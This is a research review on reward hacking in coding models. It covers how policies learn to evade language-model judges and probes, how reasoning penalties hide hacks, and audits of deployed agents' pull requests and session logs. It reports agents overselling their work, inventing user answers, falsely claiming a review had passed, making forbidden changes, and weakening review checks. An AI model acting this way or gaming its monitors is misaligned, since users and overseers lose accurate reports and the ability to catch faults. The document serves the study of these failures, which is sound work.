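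These results come from one small model that wrote no reasoning before its answers. The problems fit in a single file, and the researchers knew about the only loophole in advance. The model never wrote a pull request description or summarised a long session of work. A larger agent would have more ways to present a bad patch but would also solve more problems honestly, so the percentages in the table are a poor guide to how often it would game a reviewer.

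### When a hack still pays

Wong and colleagues made their simulated judges, which matched or beat the real ones, by flipping some of the true labels at random. Their estimate of average rewards shows why such a judge can work if it is right 90% of the time. A hack earns 3.5 and loses 3 nine times in ten:

3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

An honest attempt earns 0.5 for code that compiles. Around the time hacking takes hold, about 35% of honest attempts solve the problem, and the judge wrongly penalises one in ten:

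0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honest work pays better here. The same calculation gives the accuracy at which the advantage disappears. If the model solves a share *s* of problems honestly and the judge is right with probability *a* on hacks and honest attempts alike, the two rewards are equal when

*a* = 1 − *s*/2

With *s* at 35%, the judge has to be right more than 82.5% of the time. If the judge's errors are random, the model can't make it less accurate, but it may still not be accurate enough. If such a judge were right 70% of the time, a hack would average 1.4 and an honest attempt 0.65.

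The real judge's figures from before training give an expected reward of about 1.49 for a hack and 1.45 for an honest attempt. Hacking was therefore rewarded about as well as honest work before the model had learned to evade the judge, and the judge failed partly because it missed a third of the hacks. But the simulated judge with 70% accuracy gave hacking a much larger advantage in expected reward and still did no worse than the real judge. That comparison is better evidence that the model exploited patterns in the real judge's errors.

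The judge can be less accurate if the model solves more problems honestly. If the model could solve 60% of them, a judge that was right 70% of the time would be enough to break even. Wong and colleagues swapped in easier problems, which raised the starting success rate from 20% to 49%. Hacking became less common both with and without a judge. Without one, it took hold in 60% of runs, down from every run on the hard set.

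The break-even formula can't explain that last result, since a hack always earns the full reward when there is no judge. A likely reason is that the training compares attempts at the same problem. As in the experiments by Shum and colleagues, it subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt out of 16 is a hack and all the honest ones fail, the hack gets a training signal of 3.9. If eight honest attempts also succeed, the hack and the eight correct solutions each get only 0.9, so the model learns to solve problems while it learns to cheat.

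Training on easier problems delayed hacking by about 70 steps on average. Models trained this way later solved about four percentage points more of the test problems, even among runs that hacked. Doubling the length of training on the easy set hardly changed the results, so the easier problems did more than postpone the hacking.

### Evasion that carries over to other judges

A test on labelled answers would not have shown which judge to use. Before training, Qwen3-235B and GLM 5.1, a larger model from another developer, had almost the same accuracy (86% and 85%), and each caught 67% of the hacks. But models trained against GLM 5.1 went on to solve 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3-235B. Across the four judges compared, the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy during training, though four is a small sample.

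Letting the judge reason before it scored an answer made Qwen3-235B more accurate at the end of training, but GLM 5.1 less accurate. With reasoning, GLM 5.1 seemed more susceptible to comments that explained or justified replacing the tests. It also did badly on answers with no explanation outside the code, which it judged relatively well without reasoning.

Even for Qwen3-235B, reasoning did not help with everything. Many features became less closely linked to its mistakes, but the correlation strengthened from −0.03 to −0.09 for explanations after the code and from −0.03 to −0.06 for labelled printouts. These correlations are still weak, but they suggest that a judge that thinks longer can also give more weight to a bad argument.

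The researchers then checked whether the model had learned to evade one particular judge or judges in general. On three of the runs with Qwen3-235B, that judge's accuracy had fallen by 43%. They gave the same answers to three judges that had played no part in the training:

| Judge | Hacks caught before training | Fall in accuracy on the three runs | 95% confidence interval for the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
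| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84% | 34% | 19–50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87% | 33% | 14–51% |
| GLM 5.1 | 67% | 30% | 12–48% |

Accuracy can fall like this without any evasion, because all these judges are worse at recognising hacks than at clearing other answers, and hacks make up much more of the output late in training. Qwen3-235B, for example, would drop from 86% accuracy on the mixed labelled set to 67% on a set that contained only ordinary hacks. The same change would lower the accuracy of DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5 by only three to five points, because they already caught most hacks. Their accuracy fell much further than that, which is good evidence that the hacks had become harder to recognise.

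The intervals are wide, and Wong and colleagues suggest that stronger judges, or judges given different instructions, might have resisted. All four judges worked from the same instructions, which could have given them a shared weakness. Still, the result fits the finding by Hossain and colleagues that different models often make the same mistakes. It also resembles the experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which a model trained against two easy tests became better at getting wrong programs past people. After a team trains a policy against one judge, a second judge's approval is weaker evidence than it was before, even if the second judge comes from another developer and the policy has never encountered it.

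### Penalties that are too weak or too strong

A small penalty may not prevent hacking, even with a perfect judge. If the penalty is half the reward for a correct answer, a hack that the judge always catches still earns 2 (3.5 − 1.5), while an honest attempt that the judge never wrongly flags averages 1.55. Wong and colleagues saw this in practice when penalties were light or rare. The model learned the hack despite the penalties and had no need to evade the judge.

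They use "monitor" for anything that flags hacks during training, and measured a monitor's pressure as the average penalty in the first 20 steps divided by the rest of the reward. Hacking tended to be lower when pressure was higher (correlation −0.65). This may be partly because a penalty twice the reward for a correct answer lowers the break-even accuracy for a random judge from 82.5% to about 66%.

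The evidence that heavy pressure leads models to evade monitors comes from probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. As the pressure from a probe increased, the model tended to shift its internal activity further in the direction that lowered the probe's score, with a modest correlation of −0.24. It is reasonable to expect a similar pattern with language-model judges, but the pressure from them varied too little in this study to test for it.

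A very heavy penalty could also stop the model from attempting the problem. In 40% of runs with a double penalty that grew with the probe's score, the model ended up writing trivial programs, such as one that returned its input unchanged, because these avoided the penalty that real attempts often incurred. Unlike the collapse that Shum and colleagues saw with a poor grader, this one happened because the penalty outweighed the reward for solving the problem.

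In one run with a strict probe, hacking never took hold, but the share of hacks from other runs that the probe detected fell from 89% before the run to 48% afterwards. Almost everything the probe flagged during training was a false alarm, and the model gradually learned to stop triggering it. A team that tracked only the hacking rate would have called the run a success and been left with a monitor that missed about half of any later hacks.

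The researchers also tried discarding flagged answers instead of penalising them. Even with perfect labels, four of ten runs ended in hacking. The labels counted an answer as a hack only if it replaced the tests and failed to solve the problem. Correct answers that also replaced the tests stayed in the training data and earned full rewards, so replacing tests became more common. A code reviewer would have the same flaw if it objected to invented test results only when the patch was wrong. With the real judges, discarding worked no better than a penalty.

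Wong and colleagues built two other tasks to test whether these lessons applied beyond the LeetCode problems. They combined a more capable judge, a lower threshold for flagging answers, and easier problems. In one task, the model gave medical advice and could gain reward by agreeing with a patient's mistaken guess. The combined changes reduced this behaviour to the level of a model trained without the faulty reward, with no loss of performance.

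In the other, the model wrote short biographies and could gain reward by inventing details. The original judge made no difference, but the improved one cut the share of hacked biographies by 86 percentage points. The biographies were still less accurate than those of a model trained on a sound reward. The reference text supported 32% of their claims, compared with 49% for the other model. The researchers do not think better monitoring can replace careful design of the task and its tests.

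### Penalising the reasoning instead of the patch

Qwen3-4B wrote no reasoning, so these experiments could not show what happens when a penalty applies to a model's reasoning. Google provided an example when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the detailed findings from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

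During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% increase accurately reflects how many more shortcuts the model took, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, there were 126 at the end. The number it didn't mention in its reasoning would have risen from 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Most of the drop in telltale vocabulary must then have come from reasoning that still mentioned the shortcut, but more briefly or in different words. This would have made a monitor that searches for telltale terms less effective, and would have had a smaller effect on one that evaluates the meaning of the reasoning.

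Google also looked at a comparable run from after it had stopped showing the grader the model's reasoning, and in that run the model mentioned its hacks at a roughly constant rate. The penalty, rather than ordinary training, therefore probably caused the decline, although the comparison involves only one pair of small runs. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, quotes Google as saying that it avoids using its monitors' output as a training signal so that the model's reasoning remains useful for detecting misbehaviour.

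A penalty on the model's reasoning lowers the reward for describing a hack but not for the hack itself, so the easiest way to avoid the penalty is to keep hacking and stop writing about it. A penalty on the finished patch lowers the reward for the hack itself whenever the judge recognises it. The model can then also get more reward by solving the problem, as it did under the more accurate simulated judges. But a patch also includes comments and explanations, and Qwen3-4B could keep hacking and stop admitting it there. The share of its hacks in which it admitted that the code was faulty fell from 42% to 6%.

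Showing the grader only the patch may not keep the reasoning honest. In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, Drori and colleagues (2026) tested penalties on outputs alone and found that they can obscure a model's reasoning. Wong and colleagues summarise the result more cautiously, as a sign that such penalties may also lead a model to disguise its reasoning. One plausible explanation is that the same network writes both the reasoning and the patch, so a habit of leaving faults unmentioned can spread from one to the other. Reasoning that never mentions a hack may also tend to lead to a patch that looks clean, in which case training rewards the two together.

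The steady rate of mentions in Google's comparison run suggests that this indirect effect can be small. Its size probably depends on how heavily the grader penalises the output and how long training lasts. Hiding the reasoning from the grader removes the direct incentive to censor it, but a lab would still need to check whether the model keeps mentioning in its reasoning the shortcuts it takes in its code.

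## Predicting which weaknesses of a grader training will find

Qwen3-235B and GLM 5.1 caught the same share of hacks before Wong and colleagues trained policies against them, but one held up better than the other during training. A team choosing a grader would like to know beforehand which of the grader's weaknesses a policy will learn to exploit. The most direct evidence comes from mathematics, where the grader only has to compare a short answer with the correct one.

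Graders make strange mistakes even at this simple job. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that GPT-4o accepted answers consisting only of punctuation up to 35% of the time. A grader that is accurate on ordinary answers can still make such mistakes. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) made a small grader more accurate on a fixed set of answers by fine-tuning it. A policy trained against the fine-tuned grader then learned to submit single symbols and gibberish, which did not happen with the less accurate original.

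A policy can learn such a trick only if it sometimes produces it and the grader rewards it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), Lyu, Zhao and Qin therefore multiply the two rates to get a pattern's exposure:

exposure = responses per training step × share of the starting policy's responses that show the pattern × share of those that the grader wrongly accepts

This is the number of undeserved rewards that the pattern can expect to earn per step at the start of training. Here is an invented example with 256 responses per step:

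| Pattern | Share of responses | Wrongly accepted | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare claim that the answer is right | 0.5% | 90% | 1.15 |
| Single punctuation mark | 2% | 60% | 3.07 |
| Random characters | 5% | 10% | 1.28 |

The punctuation mark receives more than twice as many rewards per step as either the bare claim, which is the grader's worst flaw, or random characters, which are the policy's most common bad habit. If a habit takes hold after about 400 rewards, the punctuation mark does so around step 130, when the bare claim has received only about 150. In practice these reward rates climb during training, because each reward makes the pattern more common.

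### Testing the prediction

Lyu and colleagues studied 14 patterns of empty or irrelevant answers, including gibberish, a lone verdict word, and an opening phrase with no reasoning after it. Their policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced these only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so they fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some of them with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and they rotated these amounts across three versions of the policy, so a pattern that a grader readily accepted could be rare in one version and common in another.

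They measured how often each version produced each pattern, and how often each of seven graders accepted it across 471 problems. They recorded the exposures before training. Of the 36 main runs, 24 covered every combination of four graders, hard or easy problems, and the three policies. Nine more tried three other graders on hard problems, and three used a policy without planted patterns. Each run had 300 steps of 256 responses, with the grader's verdict as the only reward. They counted a pattern as exploited once the rate of wrong answers that showed the pattern and were accepted by the grader had risen by at least five percentage points in two evaluations in a row.

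The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest false approval rate in 6 of these 12 runs, and was the policy's most frequent pattern in 2. In 5 runs, neither was true.

These 12 runs started from only three policies, so they are not 12 independent tests. Lyu and colleagues ran a cleaner test with six more runs, each with its own starting policy. They planted two patterns, making up 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and chose pairs for which exposure disagreed with one of its two factors. In one run, the grader accepted an unsupported explanation 90% of the time and a claim of authority 61% of the time, but the policy produced the claim 3.6 times as often. Exposure was therefore 1.35 for the explanation and 3.33 for the claim, and the policy exploited the claim first, at step 60. The recorded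 prediction was step 82, with a range of 44 to 153. In all six runs, the predictions named the right pattern and exploitation began within the predicted range, though always earlier than the central estimate.

In four other runs, a rule rejected one pattern outright, as a team might do after discovering a flaw. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first in three of these runs, while the false approval rate did so in none. Two of the runs blocked the pattern that had prevailed in a main run. This delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one and 20 in the other, because the policy moved on to a different pattern.

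The false approval rate is more useful for predicting whether the policy will exploit a pattern at all. In the 24 core runs, it separated exploited patterns from the rest with an AUC of 0.937, compared with 0.974 for exposure. The grader's accuracy on ordinary answers had an AUC of 0.379, worse than guessing. A more accurate grader can be easier to exploit. Of the two graders from the study by Huang and colleagues, the fine-tuned one was more accurate (98% against 93%), but it accepted a lone symbol on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned grader in all three runs and the original in one.

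Exposure predicts only which pattern takes over first. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the other pattern had replaced the first by the end, and each time the grader accepted the replacement more often. Once most of the policy's answers use the first pattern, only a pattern with a higher acceptance rate can do better than average. A long run can therefore end with the policy exploiting the grader's worst flaw even if it starts with a different one, provided the policy still occasionally produces the pattern that the worst flaw lets through.

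### Why hard problems mattered

All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. It had solved the easy ones five to seven times. As in the coding experiments, training compares each problem's answers with one another, in this case eight of them. If the grader accepts a share *q* of them, with a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 otherwise, the average reward is *q* and the standard deviation is √(8*q*(1 − *q*)/7). This gives an accepted answer the following training signal, or advantage:

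advantage = √(7(1 − *q*) / (8*q*))

When an empty answer is the only one in its group that the grader accepts, *q* is 1/8 and the advantage is about 2.5. When the grader also accepts five correct answers, *q* is 6/8 and the advantage falls to about 0.5. In the actual runs, the advantage of accepted exploits was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

Rejected answers matter too, because they get a negative advantage. A pattern gains on average only if the grader accepts it more often than the other answers in the group. Early in training, the more vulnerable graders accepted 19–23% of all answers to hard problems and 61–67% of answers to easy ones. A pattern with a 60% acceptance rate therefore does far better than average on hard problems but slightly worse than average on easy ones. This would explain why patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread on easy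 problems. It also fits the one wrong prediction in the blocking runs, where the grader accepted the expected winner 30% of the time and the policy's starting answers 26% of the time. But the hard and easy problems came partly from different collections, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

Wong and colleagues' finding that easier problems reduced hacking in code fits this account, but Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes a case where very easy tasks encouraged hacking. A small model wrote short texts that had to meet a list of requirements, and it received a hidden bonus for using the word "silver". The word appeared in half of the responses after 38 training steps when the requirements were almost impossible to meet, after 47 when only the easiest requirement counted, and after 58 to 77 when the requirements were moderately difficult.

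The two results are compatible because the rewards were different. For Lyu and colleagues, an exploit earned the same reward as a correct answer, so it gained little when most answers were correct. Prime Intellect added its bonus to the reward for the task, so if every response does the task perfectly, their rewards differ only by the bonus. Similarly, when every patch passes, Shum and colleagues' combined rewards differ only by the grader's score.

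### From empty answers to bad patches

The patterns in these experiments are poor models of a bad patch. Without planting, their combined exposure would have stayed below 0.03 even if a grader had accepted every one, about 70 times lower than the exposure of any pattern the policy exploited first. The policy did not exploit the grader in the three runs without planted patterns. Some newer graders also rarely accept empty answers. Qwen3.8-27B accepted one pattern on 1.5% of problems and another on 0.4%, and never accepted the rest, so the researchers did not train against it.

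Coding agents, however, often cheat without any planting. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives agents tools and opportunities for shortcuts, and it found exploit rates from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a METR report that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early set of coding tasks.

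Developers can also teach models to cheat by accident. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Khalifa, Khan and colleagues gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and its test in another. Two of eight models learned to cheat through reward training alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on OpenAI's o4-mini solutions that had passed the test. About 1.2% of these solutions were hacks, and after further training two of the larger models cheated more than 80% of the time. The fine-tuning seems to have influenced which hack a model used. One model that had seen o4-mini's solutions rewrote the test, whereas one that hadn't changed the puzzle's target number.

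The code experiments only partly support exposure as a predictor. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) examined 325 training runs on LeetCode problems with loopholes in the tests. A policy that hacked more often at the start did not always reach the point of mostly hacking sooner. Even with the same starting policy, the time to reach that point depended on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of attempts per problem. Exposure is used to compare patterns within one run, where these settings are the same for every pattern, so it could still predict their order correctly.

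Another of their results is harder to reconcile with it. In one environment, a solution earned full reward for passing the few example tests in the problem statement. Among the solutions that passed only those examples, ordinary wrong algorithms were common and hard-coded answers were much rarer, yet hard-coding came to dominate. Perhaps wrong algorithms increased first and hard-coding overtook them later. Another possibility is that wrong algorithms are a different mistake on every problem, while hard-coding is one habit that works on all of them, so rewarding it on one problem makes it more likely on the next. If so, an audit should count habits that carry over between tasks. The exposure of a category like "subtly wrong code" would be misleadingly high because it combines many unrelated mistakes.

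Deng and colleagues built a simulator that models this spread between problems. After they fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it predicted when hacking would take over in a 4-billion-parameter model with an average error of 11%. Estimates from five real runs of the larger model were off by 24%. The simulator requires trial runs and a reliable way to detect the hack, which a team worried about unknown flaws in its reviewer may not have.

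An empty answer is never correct, so all its rewards are undeserved. When a grader reviews patches, however, a thorough-sounding description can accompany a good patch, and training then reinforces the description along with the code. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) saw signs of this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, where they gave a grader known biases, such as a bonus for self-praise. The policy exploited a bias in six of eight settings, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. In the fastest case, good and poor answers were about equally likely to contain the favoured feature early in training. In the two slowest, the odds for good answers were a little over half those for poor ones. Six runs are few, but they suggest that exposure would understate the risk from text that often comes with good work.

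### What an audit of a patch reviewer would measure

An equivalent audit would begin with patches that the starting policy writes for its training tasks. The team would use stronger hidden tests or human reviewers to identify the bad patches, then count how many show each habit, such as special-casing visible tests or falsely claiming to have run tests. Where a habit can be separated from the patch, the model reviewer would judge each bad patch with and without it, as Moon and colleagues did with comments. Some habits are awkward to count because they come in degrees. In that study, for example, the leniency towards long variable names began with names of just two characters.

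Suppose, again with 256 attempts per step, that 2% of attempts contain special cases and the reviewer approves 40% of those. That makes about two undeserved approvals per step. Suppose also that 30% of attempts are ordinary bad patches with a confident description, which raises their approval rate by 12 percentage points. That adds about nine approvals per step. A ranking of the reviewer's most glaring failures would put the special cases first and might leave out the descriptions. The comparison is rough, because a difference of 12 points gives training only a weak signal to favor confident descriptions over plain ones. The audit should therefore also record how often the reviewer approves the policy's other attempts at the same task, and how often good patches show the habit.

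Rare habits are the hardest to measure. If a habit is missing from 4,000 samples, its true frequency could still be about 0.075%. Low frequency may only delay exploitation. In Prime Intellect's experiments, a rewarded word that the model had used in 0.16% of its stories appeared in 48% of them after 100 steps. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* tried to estimate rare coding exploits with less computation, by starting the model off with reasoning that pointed towards an exploit and correcting for how unlikely that reasoning was. Early estimates were between a hundred and a hundred thousand times too low, because most of the early exploits followed reasoning that never mentioned cheating. An audit that searched an agent's reasoning for signs of intent would miss such exploits too, so it would have to check the patches themselves.

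## What coding agents say about their work in real use

Anyone auditing a reviewer needs to know how often agents misdescribe their patches. The rates so far come from models in training or from text that researchers planted. Two large sets of records cover ordinary use: pull requests that agents submitted to public projects, and logs of people's sessions with agents.

### Descriptions that don't match the patch

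Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests written by OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. The study included only merged or closed pull requests from public projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark).

They couldn't read all of these by hand, so they gave each request a score between 0 and 1:

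score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The scope part of the score is high if the length of the description suits the amount of code changed. The file-type part is high if the patch changes the kinds of file that the description mentions, so an agent loses points if it says it added tests but changed no test file. The task-type part is high if the wording suits the kind of task, such as a bug fix. 406 requests (1.7%) scored below 0.61, which the researchers counted as a clear mismatch.

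The score doesn't depend on what the code does, so the hard-coded date parser would pass easily. Its description reports a bug fix, the patch changes the expected file, and both are short. The claim that the function now supports day-first dates is false, but the formula doesn't test it. Language models also had the most trouble noticing this kind of falsehood in commit messages.

To check the score's accuracy, two of the researchers labelled 600 requests themselves. Of the requests the detector flagged, 74% had a description that clearly didn't match (its precision). The detector flagged 55% of all requests with such a description (its recall). These rates correspond to 42 mismatches and 31 flags, 23 of them correct.

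If the detector's precision (0.74) and recall (0.55) held across the whole collection, the true number of mismatches would be about 406 × 0.74 / 0.55, or 550, which is 2.4% of the requests. But the researchers spread their sample evenly over agents, tasks and score ranges, so low scores were more common in the sample than in the collection. The precision may still hold for the full collection, but the recall probably doesn't. The detector missed 19 mismatches among the 569 sampled requests it passed. If it missed them at the same rate among the 22,841 it passed in the full collection, the total would exceed 1,000, or about 4.6%. That is probably too high, because mismatches should be more common just above the cut-off, where the sample had extra requests. A reasonable guess for mismatches this obvious is between 2% and 5%. Gong and colleagues caution against relying on the absolute figure,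 since they chose the cut-off using labelled examples.

They also sorted 432 requests with partly or wholly mismatched descriptions into types. In 45.4%, the agent described a change that the patch didn't contain. In 22.0% it left out significant changes, and in 18.8% it wrote only generic or placeholder text. Most of the 432 came from the detector's flags, and the detector's formula checks for missing files, so it finds missing changes more easily than exaggerated ones. The 45.4% may not hold for false descriptions in general.

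### Whether the mismatched requests were merged

Projects accepted 28.3% of the flagged requests and 80.0% of the others. This suggests that a false description doesn't usually get a bad patch accepted.

The difference in acceptance rates is probably larger than measured, because the detector makes mistakes. At a precision of 74%, about 105 of the 406 flagged descriptions were not clear mismatches. If projects accepted those requests at the usual rate of 80%, they would account for 84 of the 115 flagged requests that were accepted. Projects would then have accepted about one in ten of the clearly mismatched requests.

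But many of the flagged requests may have contained no changes to accept. Copilot wrote 234 of the 406, and projects accepted only eight of those 234. In 74% of Copilot's mismatches, it described changes it hadn't made. Gong and colleagues advise maintainers to check that the patch isn't empty and to look for markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress) or a line saying the agent is starting work. That advice suggests that agents sometimes opened a request with a plan and never finished the work. A project would close an empty request however well the agent had described it.

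Flagged requests also received fewer reviews on average (0.42 against 0.74) and fewer comments. The differences are small, but they are more consistent with people closing abandoned requests than with people exposing false claims.

Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are about 62% for flagged requests and 82% for the rest. Most of that remaining gap comes from Codex, whose rates were 62.5% and 87.2%. For Cursor, the difference was small enough to be chance, and Devin and Claude Code had only 13 flagged requests combined. Flagged requests were still less likely to be accepted in a statistical model that controlled for the agent, the type of task, the number of files and the amount of code changed. None of these factors shows whether the agent had finished. The amount of code comes closest, but adjusting for it can easily miss the sharp difference between a small patch and no patch.

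The flagged pull requests that were merged also took longer to merge, averaging 55.8 hours compared with 16.0 for unflagged ones. A few very slow requests seem to account for much of this difference. The breakdown by agent omits three of the 115 merged flagged requests, and the averages calculated from it are about 34 and 13 hours.

So an obviously wrong description did little to help an agent get a patch accepted on these projects. The data don't show whether a wrong but plausible description helps, because the detector doesn't flag those and their patches are counted in the 80%. The acceptance rates also combine decisions people made alone with decisions that followed a model's review.

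### Overselling in recorded sessions

Session logs allow a closer check because they include the commands an agent ran and the output. Transluce, a research organisation that studies how AI systems behave, examined about 8,600 sessions in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published in August 2026. Somewhat over half the sessions came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and the rest came from Transluce staff's own use of coding agents.

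It looked for overselling and evasion of monitoring. An agent oversells if what it tells the user would lead a reasonable person to think the work is better, more complete or better tested than the log supports. An agent evades monitoring if it weakens a check on its own work without the user's permission, for instance by skipping a required review. Either counts as severe if it is flagrant or has serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going live.

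| | Public sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling, any severity | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Overselling, severe | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion, any severity | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Monitor evasion, severe | 1.9% | 0.0% |

Some overstated reports are minor. One agent fixed a missing link in a website's menu, confirmed several other things with real requests, and listed the link under "Verified working". The link was behind a login, so the agent couldn't have seen it, but the user could check it by glancing at the page.

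Some cases are much more severe. In one session, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a design and record the answers for other agents to follow. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned sixteen empty replies. The agent invented an answer each time, recorded the answers as the user's decisions and committed the file. The user then asked where the answers had come from. In another example from the study, which Selena Zhang (2026) wrote with a team at Transluce, the agent ticked off "Integration Tests Converted" in its summary, although it had just noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test.

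Some agents falsely said that a review agent had approved their work, or reported a review as passed before it had finished. In one session with several agents, the coordinating agent noticed that another agent had failed. It made the changes itself, which its instructions forbade, and marked the work as a success. Such claims could influence any later reviewer that reads them, since Shahriar and colleagues found that an earlier verdict can sway a model's own verdict.

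One user supplied 41 of the severe monitor evasion cases, almost half, possibly because that user's instructions contained explicit review rules for an agent to break. Without those 41 cases, the rate would drop from 1.9% to nearer 1%. However, many sessions had no review to evade, so the rate among sessions that did have one must be higher than 1.9%.

It isn't clear why Transluce's own sessions came out so much better. Its staff may have given their agents different tasks, watched them more closely, or used different models. The published rates by model don't explain the difference because they cover only the public sessions. People in those sessions used different models for different work, and Transluce warns against comparing the rates. Most of the public sessions used Claude Opus 4.6, which was several releases old by December 2026.

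### A model that judges what models claim

A language model, Claude Opus 5, judged each of the 8,600 logs using long written instructions, and no person read them all. To check for overselling, it had to list the agent's claims, look for evidence of each in the command output, and decide whether a user who read only the agent's messages would be misled. If the agent disclosed an omission, for example by saying "I didn't run the tests", the judge did not count that omission against it. Correcting a claim later did not clear the agent, because the judge had to assess each claim as it stood when the agent made it.

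Transluce developed these instructions in several rounds. Staff gave Claude Fable a short description of the behaviour and some annotated sessions, then edited the full version it drafted. They tested this version on 100 random sessions, read cases that the judge had rated severe, compared its verdicts with a small set labelled by hand, and revised the instructions. Then they had a model from another developer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, argue as strongly as it could that each severe case was innocent and decide whether to overturn the verdict. Where the two models disagreed, staff reviewed the case and revised the instructions again.

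Transluce used a model to judge from agents' text how often that text gives a false impression, so a session with a misleading write-up counts as honest if the write-up convinces the judge. Claude models also produced nearly all of the public sessions, so the judge may share some of the agents' blind spots.

The problem is smaller here because the judge could compare the agent's claims with the output of its commands, which a reviewer of a pull request often doesn't have. It also helps that a model from a different developer challenged the severe verdicts, although models from different developers make many of the same mistakes.

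The checks were mostly designed to catch false alarms, though. GPT-5.6 Sol could rebut severe cases but didn't look for ones the judge had missed, and the study doesn't report how often the judge wrongly flagged cases or missed them. Transluce also found omissions harder to detect than false statements, since proving that an agent never did something means checking the whole log. The judge had to treat a case as not severe if the log left any doubt. This suggests that the 1.8% figure undercounts severe overselling. It is less clear whether the 34.7% figure is too high or too low, because the sceptical check didn't cover milder cases and many of them are debatable.

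People could check the judge by reading a modest random sample of the sessions it cleared. If they read 300 and found no severe overselling, the rate of severe overselling among all cleared sessions would very probably be below 1%.

### Greenblatt's account and the replies to it

Transluce chose its behaviours partly by drawing on Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who had described his experience with coding agents in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026). He had mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on long projects with little supervision. He wrote that the models oversell their work, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished, mainly on tasks that are large or hard to check.

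One of Greenblatt's examples is a request to convert a program so that its parts could run without waiting for one another. Opus 4.5 added new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they exercised hadn't changed. In its summary, the agent presented the leftover code as a deliberate choice that kept the program compatible with older uses. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

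In Greenblatt's experience, a separate model reviewing an agent's work gives a reasonable picture of fairly simple work if he tells it to be critical and to ignore the existing write-ups. On harder work, write-ups sometimes convinced reviewers that an agent had achieved something when it hadn't. This occasionally happened even when he had told the reviewer to look for the exact kind of cheating involved, and it was much more likely when he hadn't. Agents that started their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to softer reviews.

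He describes a case where he had several agents trying to raise the same score, and asked a model to merge their approaches and explain the differences. One approach was blatantly cheating, but the model didn't mention it, and he spent time merging and tuning before he found out. When asked about cheating, the model identified it immediately, so it was able to recognize the cheating but had failed to report it.

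Greenblatt thinks training on hard-to-check tasks rewarded the agents for work that looked good to the grader, and he doesn't think they set out to deceive. An attempt that skips a difficult part without mentioning it can get as much reward as one that tries the part and visibly fails. He thinks this habit then carries over into ordinary use. Wong and colleagues observed something similar on a small scale when their model stopped admitting faults in its code.

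Greenblatt noticed a similar effect without any training. Reviewers seemed to judge a project less accurately when the system running it had already used regular reviews to decide what to do next. He presumes that using reviews this way had adapted the project to what one set of reviewers liked, and that this also swayed the next set.

All of this is informed testimony from Greenblatt, who didn't count cases, compare reviewers with and without the write-ups, or have anyone else label the work. He says his way of using agents makes the problems more common and easier to see, and he expects them to be rarer in ordinary programming with a person closely involved. He gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, it said the model had improved on many of these points.

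Transluce's figures agree with part of Greenblatt's account. The judge found at least some overselling in 34.5% of the public sessions with Opus 4.6, and Greenblatt did not select the public dataset. This agreement would be stronger evidence if Transluce had arrived at the overselling category independently. Its study also did not test Greenblatt's claim that other models accept the write-ups as accurate.

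Greenblatt was arguing partly against employees of AI companies, many of whom, he wrote, consider current models well aligned. One employee replied in the comments that the post was among the best on the site and that he didn't dispute its specific claims, but he objected that it left out how much had gone right. In his view, current models don't scheme against their developers or take strategic steps to hide mistakes, and they generally admit mistakes when asked. Greenblatt agreed that models generally admit mistakes when asked. He was less certain that they don't strategically hide them, though he thought he probably mostly agreed. Another commenter, who sided with the employee, wrote that research on scheming should focus on measuring and monitoring for now because there was little to mitigate.

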